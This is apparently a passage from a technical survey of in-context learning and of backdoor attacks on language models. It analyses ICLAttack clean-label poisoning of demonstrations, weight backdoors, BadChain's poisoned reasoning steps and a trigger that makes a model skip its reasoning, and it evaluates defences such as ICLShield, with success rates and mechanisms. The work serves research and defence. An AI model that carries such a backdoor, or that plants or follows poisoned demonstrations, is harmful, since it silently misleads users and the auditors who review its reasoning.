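Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models up to GPT-4. After 50 coin flips, most models passed when they generated 25 more, but failures were more common when they generated 100. In the main test with numbers from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on short descriptions of patients' symptoms and diagnoses. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 also gained certainty from additional data more slowly than a Bayesian learner would.

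The researchers conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. Their tests rule out an exact Bayesian learner that ignores order, at least for the models they tested. The tests are weaker evidence against the theory of Xie and colleagues, in which the model treats the prompt as a continuous document and the order of the examples can matter. When Xie and colleagues rearranged four examples, the accuracy of their small transformers changed by 10 to 40 percentage points. The tests are also consistent with the weaker claim that models are roughly Bayesian over short stretches.

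Evidence from inside networks is mixed on whether they perform Bayesian updating. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* cites experiments by Agarwal, Dalal and Misra in which small transformers closely matched exact Bayesian predictions on tasks simple enough to calculate them. In larger models, according to *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026), several studies have found internal activations that track how beliefs should change, but the models' behaviour remained brittle. Networks do not necessarily use the information that researchers can detect in them.

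A mechanism can also produce sums that look Bayesian without calculating the probability of any concept. In Gao and Gao's label-copying circuit, a Bayesian could describe the influence of the demonstrations as evidence and the influence of the words' ordinary meaning as a prior, but the attention heads only match sentences and copy labels.

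## ICLAttack and the poisoning of correctly labelled examples

An attacker can deliberately create the same ambiguity as in the three film reviews by adding a trigger phrase to some of the negative reviews in a prompt and leaving every label correct. If this plants a backdoor, the model classifies ordinary reviews correctly but labels any review containing the trigger as negative.

*Clean-label poisoning* adds a trigger to examples whose labels remain correct. Researchers had already planted backdoors through correctly labelled training data, in one case without inserting a trigger phrase (*Triggerless Backdoor Attack for NLP Tasks with Clean Labels*, 2021). In *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024) applied clean-label poisoning to demonstrations in a prompt and called the attack ICLAttack.

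### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

Let f(x) be the label a model gives to an input x, y the correct label, y* the label the attacker wants, and t(x) the same input with the trigger added. Two measures describe the attack:

clean accuracy = P[f(x) = y]

attack success rate = P[f(t(x)) = y* | y ≠ y*]

The condition after the bar limits the second measure to inputs outside the target class. For example, suppose a test set has 50 positive and 50 negative reviews, and the target is "negative". If the model labels 90 of the 100 correctly without the trigger, clean accuracy is 90%. If it labels 45 of the 50 positive reviews negative when they contain the trigger, the attack success rate is also 90%. The attack success rate excludes the negative reviews because "negative" is already the correct label for them.

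Neither number means much alone. A model that always answered "negative" would have a perfect attack success rate without any backdoor, but its clean accuracy would be only 50%. It also helps to know how often the model calls triggered reviews negative when the demonstrations are clean, since the added phrase might itself sound negative.

### Tampering with the weights or the wording

In *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models*, Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) put the backdoor into the model's weights. The attacker they consider is a company that distributes a model without knowing how people will prompt it. They fine-tuned three models, with 1.3, 2.7 and 6 billion weights, on a mixture of ordinary and triggered examples. A penalty kept the weights close to their original values so that the models could still do other tasks.

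When prompts used formats that were not in the fine-tuning, the sentiment backdoor succeeded on 48% of inputs in the smallest model, 99% in the middle one and 100% in the largest. On a task with 14 topics, the success rates were lower, at 2%, 9% and 81% respectively. The sentiment attack also made the largest model worse at translating German into English, reducing its score from about 28.5 to 11.8 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations.

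A little further training can remove such a backdoor, but it requires access to the weights, which people who use the model through a company's servers don't have. In one model, 500 steps of training on books cut the attack success rate from 97% to 6%, the same as before the attack. Kandpal and colleagues found that success also fell when the prompt's demonstrations contained the trigger but kept their usual labels, so the model can learn that the trigger and the label are unrelated. This defence worked less well in larger models, and it requires knowing the trigger.

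*Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that alters only the demonstrations, leaving the weights and the query unchanged. The attack swaps, inserts and deletes letters, or replaces words, until the model gets a particular query wrong. It has no trigger or target label, so its "attack success rate" is instead the share of correct answers that become wrong. With eight demonstrations, LLaMA-7B's accuracy on film reviews fell from 92.2% to 40.2%, an attack success rate of (92.2 − 40.2)/92.2 = 56.4%.

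More demonstrations gave the attacker more text to alter, and on the 14-topic task, success against LLaMA-7B rose from 59.4% with one demonstration to 97.7% with eight. The basic method needs a new search for every query, but a version that searches over several queries at once reached 72.3% success on queries not used in the search. *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning*, by He, Xu and colleagues, describes an attack that chooses alterations by how much they disturb the model's internal states, and its tests included GPT-4.

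### A trigger sentence or a special format

ICLAttack needs neither fine-tuning nor a search. In the trigger-sentence version, the attacker adds a short, neutral sentence to the end of some negative reviews. The table uses a placeholder for this sentence. Under the "exception rule", a review with the trigger is negative, and any other review is labelled by its sentiment.

| Review | Label in the prompt | Sentiment rule | Exception rule |
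|---|---|---|---|
| The acting was superb. | Positive | Positive | Positive |
| Two hours I will never get back. [trigger] | Negative | Negative | Negative |
| The plot makes no sense. | Negative | Negative | Negative |
| Query: A gripping thriller. [trigger] | | Positive | Negative |

Both rules fit every demonstration, so by Bayes' theorem the demonstrations don't change the rules' relative odds. The exception rule is the sentiment rule with a clause added, so a learner that prefers simple rules should keep the sentiment rule, and the attack should fail. If the attacker also poisoned the labels, each false label would count against the sentiment rule.

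In the prompt-format version, the attacker leaves the reviews unchanged but alters the fixed words between the review and its label in some of the negative demonstrations. The query then gets the altered words too, so the user doesn't have to type anything unusual, and the backdoor acts on every query for as long as the operator uses that format.

Clean accuracy for the format version of ICLAttack must refer to queries in the ordinary format. OPT-13B, for instance, had a clean accuracy of 90.17% and an attack success rate of 100%. If every query had used the altered format, the model would have labelled all the positive reviews negative, and its accuracy could not have been much above 50%.

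Zhao and colleagues assume that the attacker controls the whole deployment, including the demonstrations, while users can only submit queries, and give the example of a spam filter from an outside supplier. This assumption is generous to the attacker, since someone with that much control could change the filter's answers directly. Poisoning the demonstrations instead conceals the attack, because an inspector who reads the prompt will find only correct labels.

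The trigger-sentence version could also work with less control. If a supplier provides only the demonstrations, an accomplice can put the trigger into a message and get it past the filter. An attacker could also plant examples in an AI agent's memory. The format version depends more on the strong assumption. A service that always uses the altered format will label everything negative, and its operator will presumably notice, so the attacker has to switch between formats to stay hidden.

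### Results on 15 models

Zhao and colleagues tested 15 openly available models with 1.3 to 180 billion weights, from the OPT, GPT-Neo, GPT-J, GPT-NeoX, MPT and Falcon families. They used three datasets, SST-2 (film reviews), OLID (tweets) and AG's News (news in four topics), with the target labels "negative", "not offensive" and "world", respectively. Prompts had about 10 or 12 demonstrations, of which four to six were poisoned. The table gives SST-2 results for some of the models, in percent.

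| Model | Clean accuracy, no attack | Clean accuracy, trigger sentence | Attack success, trigger sentence | Clean accuracy, format | Attack success, format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 88.85 | 88.03 | 98.68 | 87.48 | 94.61 |
| OPT-6.7B | 91.16 | 91.27 | 99.78 | 91.32 | 99.89 |
| OPT-30B | 94.45 | 94.07 | 85.15 | 92.92 | 89.77 |
| OPT-66B | 92.86 | 93.36 | 98.24 | 94.34 | 81.85 |
| GPT-J-6B | 90.94 | 90.28 | 98.35 | 87.58 | 89.58 |
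| MPT-30B | 93.68 | 93.41 | 96.81 | 90.77 | 87.90 |
| Falcon-180B | 92.97 | 94.51 | 86.58 | 95.06 | 80.76 |

Across all 15 models, the trigger sentence succeeded on at least 85% of positive reviews and the altered format on at least 80%. Clean accuracy usually changed by only a point or two. It fell most in the smallest GPT-Neo model, from 78.36% to 72.93% under the trigger-sentence attack.

The trigger sentence's success rate rose quickly with the number of poisoned examples and stayed above 90% once there were more than four. The altered format succeeded more than 80% of the time even with the fewest poisoned examples tested.

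The sentence did not itself sound negative. When Zhao and colleagues added it to the queries but kept the demonstrations clean, the three smallest OPT models labelled only 0.99%, 1.32% and 2.64% of the positive reviews as negative.

On AG's News, the two versions succeeded on 82% to 100% of inputs. Uneven labels in the prompts may have helped the attack somewhat. Clean-label poisoning requires every poisoned example to belong to the target class, so at least four of about 12 demonstrations had the label "world", compared with three in an even split over four topics.

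### What a constant answer would score on OLID

The highest attack success rates were on OLID, where 12 of the 20 results were exactly 100%. These results are also the weakest evidence for the attack, because a program that always answered "not offensive", the attacker's target label, would have a success rate of 100% too. *SemEval-2019 Task 6* (Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues, 2019) and *On The Robustness of Offensive Language Classifiers* (2022) both report that 620 of the 860 tweets in the OLID test set are not offensive, so the same program would have a clean accuracy of 72.1%.

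Zhao and colleagues do not make this comparison. Their clean accuracies under attack ranged from 71.68% to 76.92%. Their rounded percentages imply that they used 858 of the tweets, 619 of them not offensive, so always answering "not offensive" would score 72.14%. OPT-1.3B scored exactly 72.14% before any attack.

This does not prove that the models gave a constant answer. Suppose a model catches d offensive tweets and wrongly flags e harmless ones. Then

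number correct = 619 + d − e

A model that catches 100 offensive tweets and wrongly flags 100 harmless ones has the same accuracy as one that flags nothing. But the formula gives a minimum for the effect of the attack. With the trigger-sentence demonstrations in its prompt, OPT-30B classified 649 tweets without the trigger correctly, so it must have caught at least 30 of the 239 offensive ones. It caught none of the offensive tweets once they contained the trigger, so the trigger changed its answer on at least 30 of them, or 13%. For OPT-1.3B, the same calculation gives a minimum of only four.

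The true effect could be much larger. Measuring it would require the control that Zhao and colleagues ran on SST-2, with the trigger in the query and clean demonstrations, but they do not report it for OLID. Because the classes are imbalanced, the organizers of the original OLID competition scored each class separately and averaged the results instead of using plain accuracy. On that measure, the constant answer gets 0.42, compared with 0.829 for the winning system.

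SST-2 does not have this problem because its test set is almost evenly divided. Judging by the reported percentages, 909 of its 1,821 reviews are positive, so a model that always gave the same answer would score about 50%. OPT-6.7B scored 91% on ordinary reviews, and the trigger sentence made it call 907 of the 909 positive ones negative. When the demonstrations were clean, the same model called only 24 of them negative.

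The overall conclusion does not depend on OLID. Averaged over both versions of the attack and the five OPT models tested on all three datasets, the success rate is 96.4% with OLID and 94.6% without it.

### The position of the trigger

If a model has inferred that reviews containing a certain sentence are negative, the sentence's position in the review should not matter. Zhao and colleagues moved the sentence to the start or to random places in both the demonstrations and the query. They also tried a rare word and an unusual grammatical structure as triggers. The table gives attack success in percent on SST-2.

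| Trigger | Position | OPT-1.3B | OPT-2.7B | OPT-6.7B | OPT-13B | OPT-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | End | 98.68 | 94.50 | 99.78 | 93.18 | 85.15 |
| Sentence | Start | 9.90 | 26.18 | 36.19 | 10.89 | 11.00 |
| Sentence | Random | 15.29 | 34.54 | 19.80 | 11.11 | 9.02 |
| Rare word | End | 40.37 | 52.81 | 85.04 | 57.10 | 23.10 |
| Grammatical structure | End | 85.15 | 83.72 | 70.41 | 68.32 | 51.05 |

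On OPT-6.7B, the attack's success rate fell from 99.78% with the sentence at the end to 36.19% with it at the start and 19.80% with it at random positions. The models readily learned the rule "ends with this sentence" but not "begins with this sentence", although the two rules are equally simple and the prompts supported them equally well. The models had not learned the abstract rule that the sentence means "negative" wherever it appears.

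A backdoor need not depend so much on the trigger's position. Kandpal and colleagues put a single-token trigger at a random place in each input, and after fine-tuning it still worked almost every time on sentiment tasks in the larger models. Thousands of weight updates can apparently teach a model to respond to a trigger anywhere in the input, but half a dozen demonstrations do not.

The likely reason is the distance between the trigger and the label. When the trigger is at the end of the review, the last few words before the answer are the same in the query as in the poisoned demonstrations, where the next word is always a negative label. A model can then give the attacker's answer just by continuing a repeated passage. When the trigger is at the start, the rest of the review separates it from the label, and the only shared words right before the answer are the fixed ones that precede every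 label. The success of the format version fits this explanation, since its altered words are also right next to the label.

Induction heads are good at this kind of copying. *Mechanism of Task-oriented Information Removal in In-context Learning* (2025) describes the usual account, in which these heads find the demonstrations most like the query and copy their labels, but objects that copying cannot explain how models sometimes give a correct label that appears in no demonstration. This is a good objection to copying as a complete theory of in-context learning, but it does not apply to ICLAttack, because the attacker's label always appears in the prompt. Copying plays a small part in ordinary few-shot classification, and ICLAttack may work by making it strong enough to override the demonstrated task.

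Copying alone doesn't explain some of the results, though. An unusual grammatical structure succeeded 72% of the time on average, even though it can recur without the same words recurring. Placing a trigger at the end is not enough either. The final punctuation mark is as close to the label as a trigger can get, but it had almost no influence on the GPT-3 models that Si and colleagues tested, and the rare word succeeded only 52% of the time on average. A whole repeated sentence may work better because it gives the model more to match.

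The experiments measured only outputs, so the explanation remains a guess. A direct test would be to disable induction heads and function vector heads separately and count how many reviews containing the trigger the model still labels negative.

A comparison with an earlier attack, from the DecodingTrust benchmark, suggests the same conclusion. That attack uses malicious instructions and changes the labels of the poisoned demonstrations. On three models, it succeeded on 89% to 91% of SST-2 reviews, compared with 97% to 98% for ICLAttack's trigger sentence. False labels are stronger evidence for an exception rule, so a learner that weighed the two rules should have been easier to fool with them. The attacks also differ in other ways, so the comparison is suggestive at most.

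### Defences that clean up the text

Zhao and colleagues tried five existing defences on SST-2. One of them, ONION, deletes words that make a text unusually hard to predict. Another translates the text into German and back, and a third changes its sentence structure. The fourth adds clean examples, and the fifth adds an instruction meant to counteract bias. The table shows averages over five OPT models, in percent.

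| Defence | Clean accuracy, trigger sentence | Attack success, trigger sentence | Clean accuracy, format | Attack success, format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7 | 94.3 | 90.7 | 96.0 |
| ONION | 88.4 | 87.0 | 88.8 | 98.2 |
| Translation and back | 88.6 | 93.6 | 90.4 | 83.5 |
| Rewritten grammar | 79.1 | 67.7 | 88.9 | 89.3 |
| Clean examples | 92.0 | 83.7 | 90.9 | 91.8 |
| Instruction | 90.1 | 94.4 | 90.4 | 93.5 |

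ONION looks for odd words, but the trigger is an ordinary sentence. Translating the text into German and back did little to stop the attack, perhaps because a short, plain sentence comes back mostly intact. Rewriting the grammar reduced the attack's success the most, but it also reduced clean accuracy by over 12 points.

Clean examples did not reduce clean accuracy. Their effect on the attack varied widely by model. They cut the trigger sentence's success rate from 85.15% to 52.81% on OPT-30B but only from 99.78% to 99.23% on OPT-6.7B. ICLShield, a later defence, selects the clean examples more carefully.

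### Reruns on newer models

In *ICLShield*, Ren, Liang and colleagues (2025) reran ICLAttack without a defence as a baseline for their own method. The table compares the rerun's success rates on SST-2 with the original ones for the trigger sentence.

| Model | Zhao and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 99.78% | 99.78% |
| OPT-30B | 85.15% | 99.67% |
| GPT-J-6B | 98.35% | 71.73% |
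| GPT-Neo-2.7B | 97.91% | 33.66% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | not tested | 93.26% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | not tested | 47.63% |
| GPT-3.5 | not tested | 6.86% |
| GPT-4o | not tested | 7.16% |

The figures for OPT-6.7B are identical, while those for GPT-Neo-2.7B differ by 64 points. On AG's News, success against GPT-J fell from 94.35% to 26.28%. The reason is unclear, but Zhao and colleagues list sensitivity to the choice of demonstrations among the limitations of their attack, and a different choice might explain the gap. A single success rate for one model is weak evidence of how well the attack would work with another set of examples.

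The results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o matter more. GPT-3.5 misclassified 4.65% of ordinary reviews in this test, so a success rate of 6.86% barely exceeds its normal error rate. GPT-4o misclassified 1.63% of ordinary reviews, so the attack may have had a small effect. On AG's News the rates were 5.58% and 11.78%. The original paper's title refers to "universal vulnerabilities", which is too strong a description of clean-label poisoning.

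These models may resist because they classify sentiment so reliably. The demonstrations do not favour the exception rule over the sentiment rule, so the outcome depends on the model's prior preference. Instruction tuning could contribute, since it increased PaLM models' reliance on the ordinary meaning of labels. Size does not fully explain the differences between models, because LLaMA-3-8B and LLaMA-2-7B are about equally large but differ by 46 points.

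Zhao and colleagues report a success rate of 92.67% against GPT-4 when it summarized short Chinese texts. But in that experiment they changed the outputs of the poisoned demonstrations and added a biased instruction, so it was not a clean-label attack.

GPT-4o is far behind the best models of 2026, and it is not known how those models respond to ICLAttack. They probably classify film reviews at least as reliably as GPT-4o, which should protect them. A harder test would be a task on which the model has weaker expectations about the labels. For example, GPT-6.1 Sol readily followed wrong labels for peptides when given hundreds of them.

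### Poisoned steps in written reasoning

*BadChain* (Xiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) attacks prompts whose demonstrations include a chain of thought. In some demonstrations, it adds a trigger to the question, inserts an extra step near the end of the reasoning, and changes the answer to match. For arithmetic, the extra step multiplies the result by a fixed number. When a new question contains the trigger, the model tends to write the extra step itself and give the altered answer. The poisoned answers are wrong, so this is not clean-label poisoning.

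Over six sets of questions on arithmetic, common sense and symbols, the attack succeeded 97.0% of the time on GPT-4, 87.1% on PaLM 2, 85.1% on GPT-3.5 and 76.6% on Llama 2. In a control experiment with the trigger and the wrong answers but no extra step, success never exceeded 18.3%, so the models learned what to do from the written step rather than from the wrong answers alone. Taking a majority vote over ten outputs offered no protection and usually made the attack slightly more successful.

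Xiang and colleagues conclude that models with stronger reasoning are more vulnerable. They base this on only four models, but later results for Llama 3 do show that newer models are still vulnerable. *ELBA-Bench* (2025) reports an attack success rate of 99.24% on LLaMA-3-8B-Chat with school maths problems. Ren and colleagues got 98.33% on LLaMA-3-8B with the same problems, but only 29.24% on multiple-choice questions about common sense. ICLAttack had succeeded on less than half of the film reviews with this model. Demonstrations that merely permit an unwanted rule may be losing their effect on newer models, while those that spell the rule out still work. The two attacks involve different tasks, so this comparison is loose.

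The trigger's position mattered here only on some tasks. Xiang and colleagues kept the trigger at the end of the demonstrated questions but moved it in the query. On the school maths problems, GPT-4 followed the attack 97.0% of the time with the trigger at the end, 6% with it in the middle and 10% with it at the beginning (the last two figures come from samples of 100 questions). On true-or-false questions, success was 99% or higher in all three positions. When asked about the trigger, GPT-4 could also explain that the trigger called for an additional operation. So on tasks like the true-or-false questions, GPT-4 seems to have learned something closer to an abstract rule.

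Defenders can look for a poisoned step in the model's written reasoning, but ICLAttack leaves no such step to find. However, on the school maths problems, LLaMA-2-7B wrote the poisoned step 86.28% of the time but reached the attacker's answer only 8.34% of the time, no doubt partly because it often got the rest of the problem wrong. An auditor would worry more about a model that gives the attacker's answer without writing the poisoned step. In the experiments of Zheng and colleagues, models gave answers that did not follow from the rule they had just written, so a trigger may have influenced an answer even when the reasoning looks clean.

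Shuffling all the words in the demonstrated reasoning cut the attack's success on GPT-4 from 97.0% to 0.4% on the school maths problems. It also cut accuracy with clean demonstrations from 91.2% to 53.5%.

Later attacks on reasoning often return to changing the model's weights. *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated* (2025) describes one that fine-tunes a model to skip its reasoning whenever the trigger appears, leaving an auditor no chain of thought to read.

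## ICLShield and the addition of clean examples

A defender who does not know the trigger can still add correctly labelled examples to the prompt, hoping they outweigh the poisoned ones. Zhao and colleagues tried this against ICLAttack, with mixed results. Ren and colleagues developed a theory of when adding clean examples should work, and used it to design ICLShield, a defence that chooses which examples to add.

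### Two concepts in one prompt

The theory extends the Bayesian account of in-context learning, in which a model infers a latent concept from its prompt. Ren and colleagues propose that a poisoned prompt teaches two concepts at once, the task T and the attacker's rule A. Given demonstrations D and a query x, the probability of an answer y is then

P(y | D, x) = P(y | T, x) P(T | D, x) + P(y | A, x) P(A | D, x)

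Take a positive review that contains the trigger, and suppose that T always gives the answer "positive" and A always gives "negative". The attacker's answer then has probability P(A | D, x), so

attack success = P(A | D, x) / [P(T | D, x) + P(A | D, x)] = 1 / [1 + P(T | D, x) / P(A | D, x)]

The ratio in the last expression varies from query to query. Ren and colleagues compare it with R = P(T | D) / P(A | D), the model's preference for the task concept before it reads the query. They prove that the first ratio, averaged over queries, is at least R. A larger ratio means a less successful attack, so they conclude that

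attack success ≤ 1 / (1 + R)

The proof does not quite support this, because a bound on an average does not bound each case. Suppose the attack concept has a probability of 0.9 on half the queries and 0.1 on the other half, which averages to 0.5. R is then 1 and the bound is 0.5, yet the attack succeeds 90% of the time on the first half. The formula works better as an estimate of average success than as an upper limit. Even the average assumes that queries with the trigger are typical of what the model predicts, and the trigger may itself be a sign of the attack concept.

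The direct evidence for two concepts comes from one experiment on OPT-1.3B. Ren and colleagues replaced the poisoned demonstrations with written instructions, one describing the sentiment task and one describing the attacker's rule, and got similar distributions of answers. This similarity does not show that the network represents two concepts.

### What each example contributes

If the examples are independent, Bayes' theorem splits R into three parts:

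R ∝ prior × (poisoned factor)^m × (clean factor)^n

The prior is P(T) / P(A), and the prompt contains m poisoned and n clean examples. Each factor is the probability of an example's label under the task concept divided by its probability under the attack concept. A factor below 1 helps the attacker, and a factor above 1 helps the defender.

The example below uses illustrative numbers and replaces the proportionality with an equality. The prior is 20, each poisoned factor is 0.1, and each of the four original clean factors is 1.5.

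| Prompt | R | Bound on attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Three poisoned and four clean examples | 20 × 0.1³ × 1.5⁴ ≈ 0.10 | 0.91 |
| Six more clean examples with a factor of 1.5 | 0.10 × 1.5⁶ ≈ 1.15 | 0.46 |
| Six more clean examples with a factor of 2.5 | 0.10 × 2.5⁶ ≈ 24.7 | 0.04 |

The choice of examples matters so much here because the factors multiply, which also helps the attacker. One more poisoned example with a factor of 0.1 cancels nearly six clean examples with a factor of 1.5, or between two and three with a factor of 2.5.

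A factor of 2.5 is hard to get in a two-class task. If the attack concept predicted labels at random for reviews without the trigger, it would be right half the time, and the factor could not exceed 1 / 0.5 = 2. To exceed 2, the defender needs examples for which the attack concept predicts the wrong label.

### How ICLShield chooses examples

The defender cannot change the prior or the poisoned examples, so ICLShield changes the clean factor. It adds a few examples from a pool of clean labelled examples to the prompt, half chosen by similarity and half by confidence. Ren and colleagues recommend adding six in total, since further examples brought little improvement.

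1. *Similarity.* A clean example that resembles the trigger might partly activate the attack concept, which would then predict the wrong label. Because the defender does not know the trigger, ICLShield converts each candidate and the whole poisoned prompt into vectors, and picks the candidates whose vectors point in the direction closest to the prompt's.
2. *Confidence.* ICLShield runs the model on each candidate with the poisoned prompt and picks the ones whose correct label gets the highest probability. These should be examples that the task concept predicts well.

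The second rule fits the theory poorly. In the illustrative prompt, the attack concept has a probability of 0.91. If the model as a whole gives a correct label a probability of 0.99, the attack concept must also give that label about 0.99, so the clean factor is close to 1. Selecting for high confidence would thus favor examples that hardly separate the two concepts, though this argument weakens if the model largely ignores the attack concept when the trigger is absent. Yet on GPT-Neo-1.3B, selecting by confidence alone cut attack success on film reviews from 92.19% to 38.50%, compared with 43.89% for similarity alone and 35.97% for both together.

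It is unclear how much either rule improves on choosing clean examples at random. Ren and colleagues report that random selection trails ICLShield by 9.20% in one comparison, but that ICLShield achieves a further reduction of 51.05% in another, where both add six examples. These figures are hard to reconcile, and both come from this one small model. A comparison across papers suggests that selection helps. On OPT-6.7B, the clean examples that Zhao and colleagues added left attack success at 99.23%, while ICLShield cut it to 30.36%.

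### Results on film reviews and news

Ren and colleagues tested 11 open models, with 1.3 to 66 billion weights, on classification, text generation and reasoning. They compared ICLShield with ONION and with translating the text into another language and back. On average, ICLShield lowered attack success by 29.14 points, compared with 3.47 for ONION and 3.06 for translation. The table gives results for ICLAttack on SST-2, in percent.

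| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, translation | Attack success, ICLShield | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, ICLShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 71.73 | 60.07 | 19.58 | 89.84 | 83.14 |
| OPT-6.7B | 99.78 | 85.26 | 30.36 | 91.27 | 86.33 |
| OPT-13B | 93.18 | 77.56 | 36.41 | 93.52 | 84.46 |
| OPT-66B | 100.00 | 95.93 | 76.35 | 87.64 | 68.59 |
| MPT-7B | 99.45 | 94.72 | 46.53 | 88.08 | 82.54 |
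| LLaMA-2-7B | 93.26 | 66.56 | 33.11 | 92.63 | 93.39 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 47.63 | 41.80 | 17.16 | 94.73 | 94.40 |

Across all 11 models, average attack success fell from 84.5% to 35.2%, and average clean accuracy fell from 88.3% to 83.1%. This is far better than the alternatives, but it is not secure, because more than a third of attacks still succeed. OPT-66B, the largest model, did worst on both measures. The two LLaMA models lost almost no accuracy.

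Clean accuracy fell more on AG's News. For GPT-NeoX-20B, it fell by 17 points, from 69.1% to 51.9%, while attack success fell by 11 points, from 20.37% to 9.29%. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, clean accuracy fell from 69.3% to 53.8%, but attack success fell much further, from 97.03% to 9.33%.

These losses in accuracy raise doubts about the successes, because a model that never answered "world", the attacker's target, would have an attack success rate of zero but get every article on world news wrong. Accuracy for each topic would show whether the added examples made models avoid "world" even when it was correct, but Ren and colleagues report only overall accuracy.

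### Generated text, written reasoning and closed models

In the generation tests, the poisoned examples taught a model to write negatively or to refuse requests when the trigger appeared. ICLShield cut the average success rate across four GPT models from 17.8% to 1.0% for the negative-writing attack and from 55.3% to 10.5% for the refusal attack. Without a defence, the smallest model also refused 71.5% of requests that did not contain the trigger, so the refusal attack hardly worked as a backdoor in that model.

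ICLShield had uneven results against BadChain, an attack that adds a false step to the demonstrated reasoning. On school maths problems, it reduced the share of answers containing the false step from 86.28% to 14.86% in LLaMA-2-7B, but only from 98.33% to 64.29% in LLaMA-3-8B. On common-sense questions, it reduced the share to about 6% in both models. Ren and colleagues do not report how the added examples affected accuracy on ordinary questions in these tests.

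ICLShield reports protection for "GPT-4" in its summary, but the model tested was GPT-4o. Since OpenAI does not release this model's internal vectors, Ren and colleagues reused examples they had selected with open models. Attack success on SST-2 fell from 7.16% to 3.88% on GPT-4o and from 6.86% to 3.67% on GPT-3.5. Both rates fell by nearly half, but the attack had rarely worked even without the defense. GPT-3.5's error rate on reviews without the trigger also fell, from 4.65% to 2.20%, so generally better classification accounts for some of the drop in attack success. These results show that the selected examples can help another model, but they provide little evidence about whether ICLShield would stop an attack that worked well on a strong one.

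### Does the theory explain ICLAttack?

A poisoned example has a low factor if its label is unlikely under the task concept, as when a favourable review is labelled "negative". In ICLAttack, the poisoned reviews are negative, so their labels are likely under the task concept. This analysis is not from Ren and colleagues, who do not work through this case.

Their own assumptions make the factor exactly 1. They suppose that the task concept always gives the correct answer, even when the trigger is present, and that the attack concept always gives the target answer. For a correctly labelled poisoned example the two answers are the same. To be more cautious, let the task concept give the label "negative" a probability of 0.95. In the illustrative prompt, R becomes

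20 × 0.95³ × 1.5⁴ ≈ 87

and the bound falls from 0.91 to about 0.01. The published formula therefore predicts that ICLAttack should almost always fail with these numbers. Against OPT-6.7B it almost always succeeded.

A different prior would not close the gap. OPT-6.7B labeled 24 of 909 positive reviews containing the trigger as negative when the examples in the prompt were clean, and 907 when they were poisoned. If these shares are treated as rough probabilities, the poisoned examples multiplied the odds of a negative label by about 17,000. With four to six poisoned examples in the prompt, each would need a factor between about 0.09 and 0.20, which correct labels cannot provide.

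The missing evidence may lie in the text of the reviews. Bayes' theorem uses the probability of each whole example, input and label together, but Ren and colleagues keep only the probability of the label given the input. This discards the fact that the trigger sentence recurs in negative reviews. Suppose a prompt has six positive and six negative reviews, and five of the negative ones contain the trigger sentence. If someone had added it to five of the 12 reviews at random, the chance that all five would be negative would be 6 in 792, or 1 in 132. A concept that ties the trigger sentence to negative reviews makes this pattern 132 times as likely as random placement does.

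That evidence would raise attack success on OPT-6.7B from 2.6%, the rate with clean demonstrations, to about 78%. A Bayesian theory that counts the inputs can explain much of ICLAttack's success, though the published version cannot. Neither version explains why the attack succeeded only 36% of the time on this model when the trigger came at the start of each review, since the coincidence is just as striking there. Copying the label that followed a repeated passage is still a better explanation of that result.

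The defence poses the same problem. If the attack concept is "follow sentiment unless the trigger appears", both concepts predict the label of every clean review without the trigger, so the clean factor is 1 and adding such reviews should have no effect. If we also count the inputs, three more clean reviews of each kind raise the chance of the coincidence from 1 in 132 to 1 in 68, which would lower attack success from 78% to about 65%. The measured drop, from 99.78% to 30.36%, was much larger. Perhaps the added examples give the model other passages to copy from, but nobody has tested this.

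For BadChain and the generation attacks, which do change the outputs, the theory has no such difficulty.

### Defensive demonstrations against poisoned weights

Adding clean demonstrations predates ICLShield. In *Test-time Backdoor Mitigation for Black-Box Large Language Models with Defensive Demonstrations*, Mo, Xu and colleagues (2023) used them against backdoors in a model's weights, where the prompt contains no poisoned examples. They assumed the defender is a developer who builds a service on someone else's model and can change only the prompt.

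They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on data that was 10% poisoned, and then added five clean demonstrations per class to each prompt. They chose these at random or by similarity to the query. A third method, "self-reasoning", used random demonstrations and added ChatGPT's explanation of each label. The table shows attack success on SST-2, in percent.

| Trigger | No defence | Random | Similar | Self-reasoning |
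|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 99.12 | 17.28 | 29.71 | 10.31 |
| Sentence | 99.01 | 60.00 | 64.14 | 52.85 |
| Biblical style | 69.08 | 38.49 | 42.00 | 27.63 |
| Grammatical structure | 100.00 | 55.00 | 61.18 | 40.46 |

Similar examples did worse than random ones in every row. This does not contradict the first half of ICLShield's method, which looks for similarity to the poisoned prompt rather than to the query. Explanations helped most. On a task of sorting questions into six types, they cut the success of the sentence trigger from 100% to 0.2%, but clean accuracy fell from 96.8% to 89.0%. Mo and colleagues traced such losses to fine-tuning the model without demonstrations. When they included demonstrations in the fine-tuning of a similar model, the loss disappeared.

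Kandpal and colleagues had been unable to defend against their own fine-tuned backdoors using the prompt alone. Mo and colleagues report more hopeful but still partial results, with half the sentence-based attacks still succeeding on film reviews. The position of the clean examples may also matter less than one might expect. *Hijacking Large Language Models via Adversarial In-Context Learning* (2023) reports that as few as two clean demonstrations, placed either before or after the altered examples, substantially weakened an attack that adds misleading tokens to the prompt's examples.

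### Retraining the model or checking its reasoning

If the attacker controls the prompt, the defender has to change something else, such as the model. In *Critical-CoT*, Truong and Le (2026) fine-tune the model to recognize poisoned demonstrations. They train it on poisoned prompts paired with responses that identify the false step and then answer correctly. They also include clean prompts, because otherwise the model starts to flag clean prompts as poisoned. A second stage uses direct preference optimization to favour the right response over both the attacker's answer and a false alarm.

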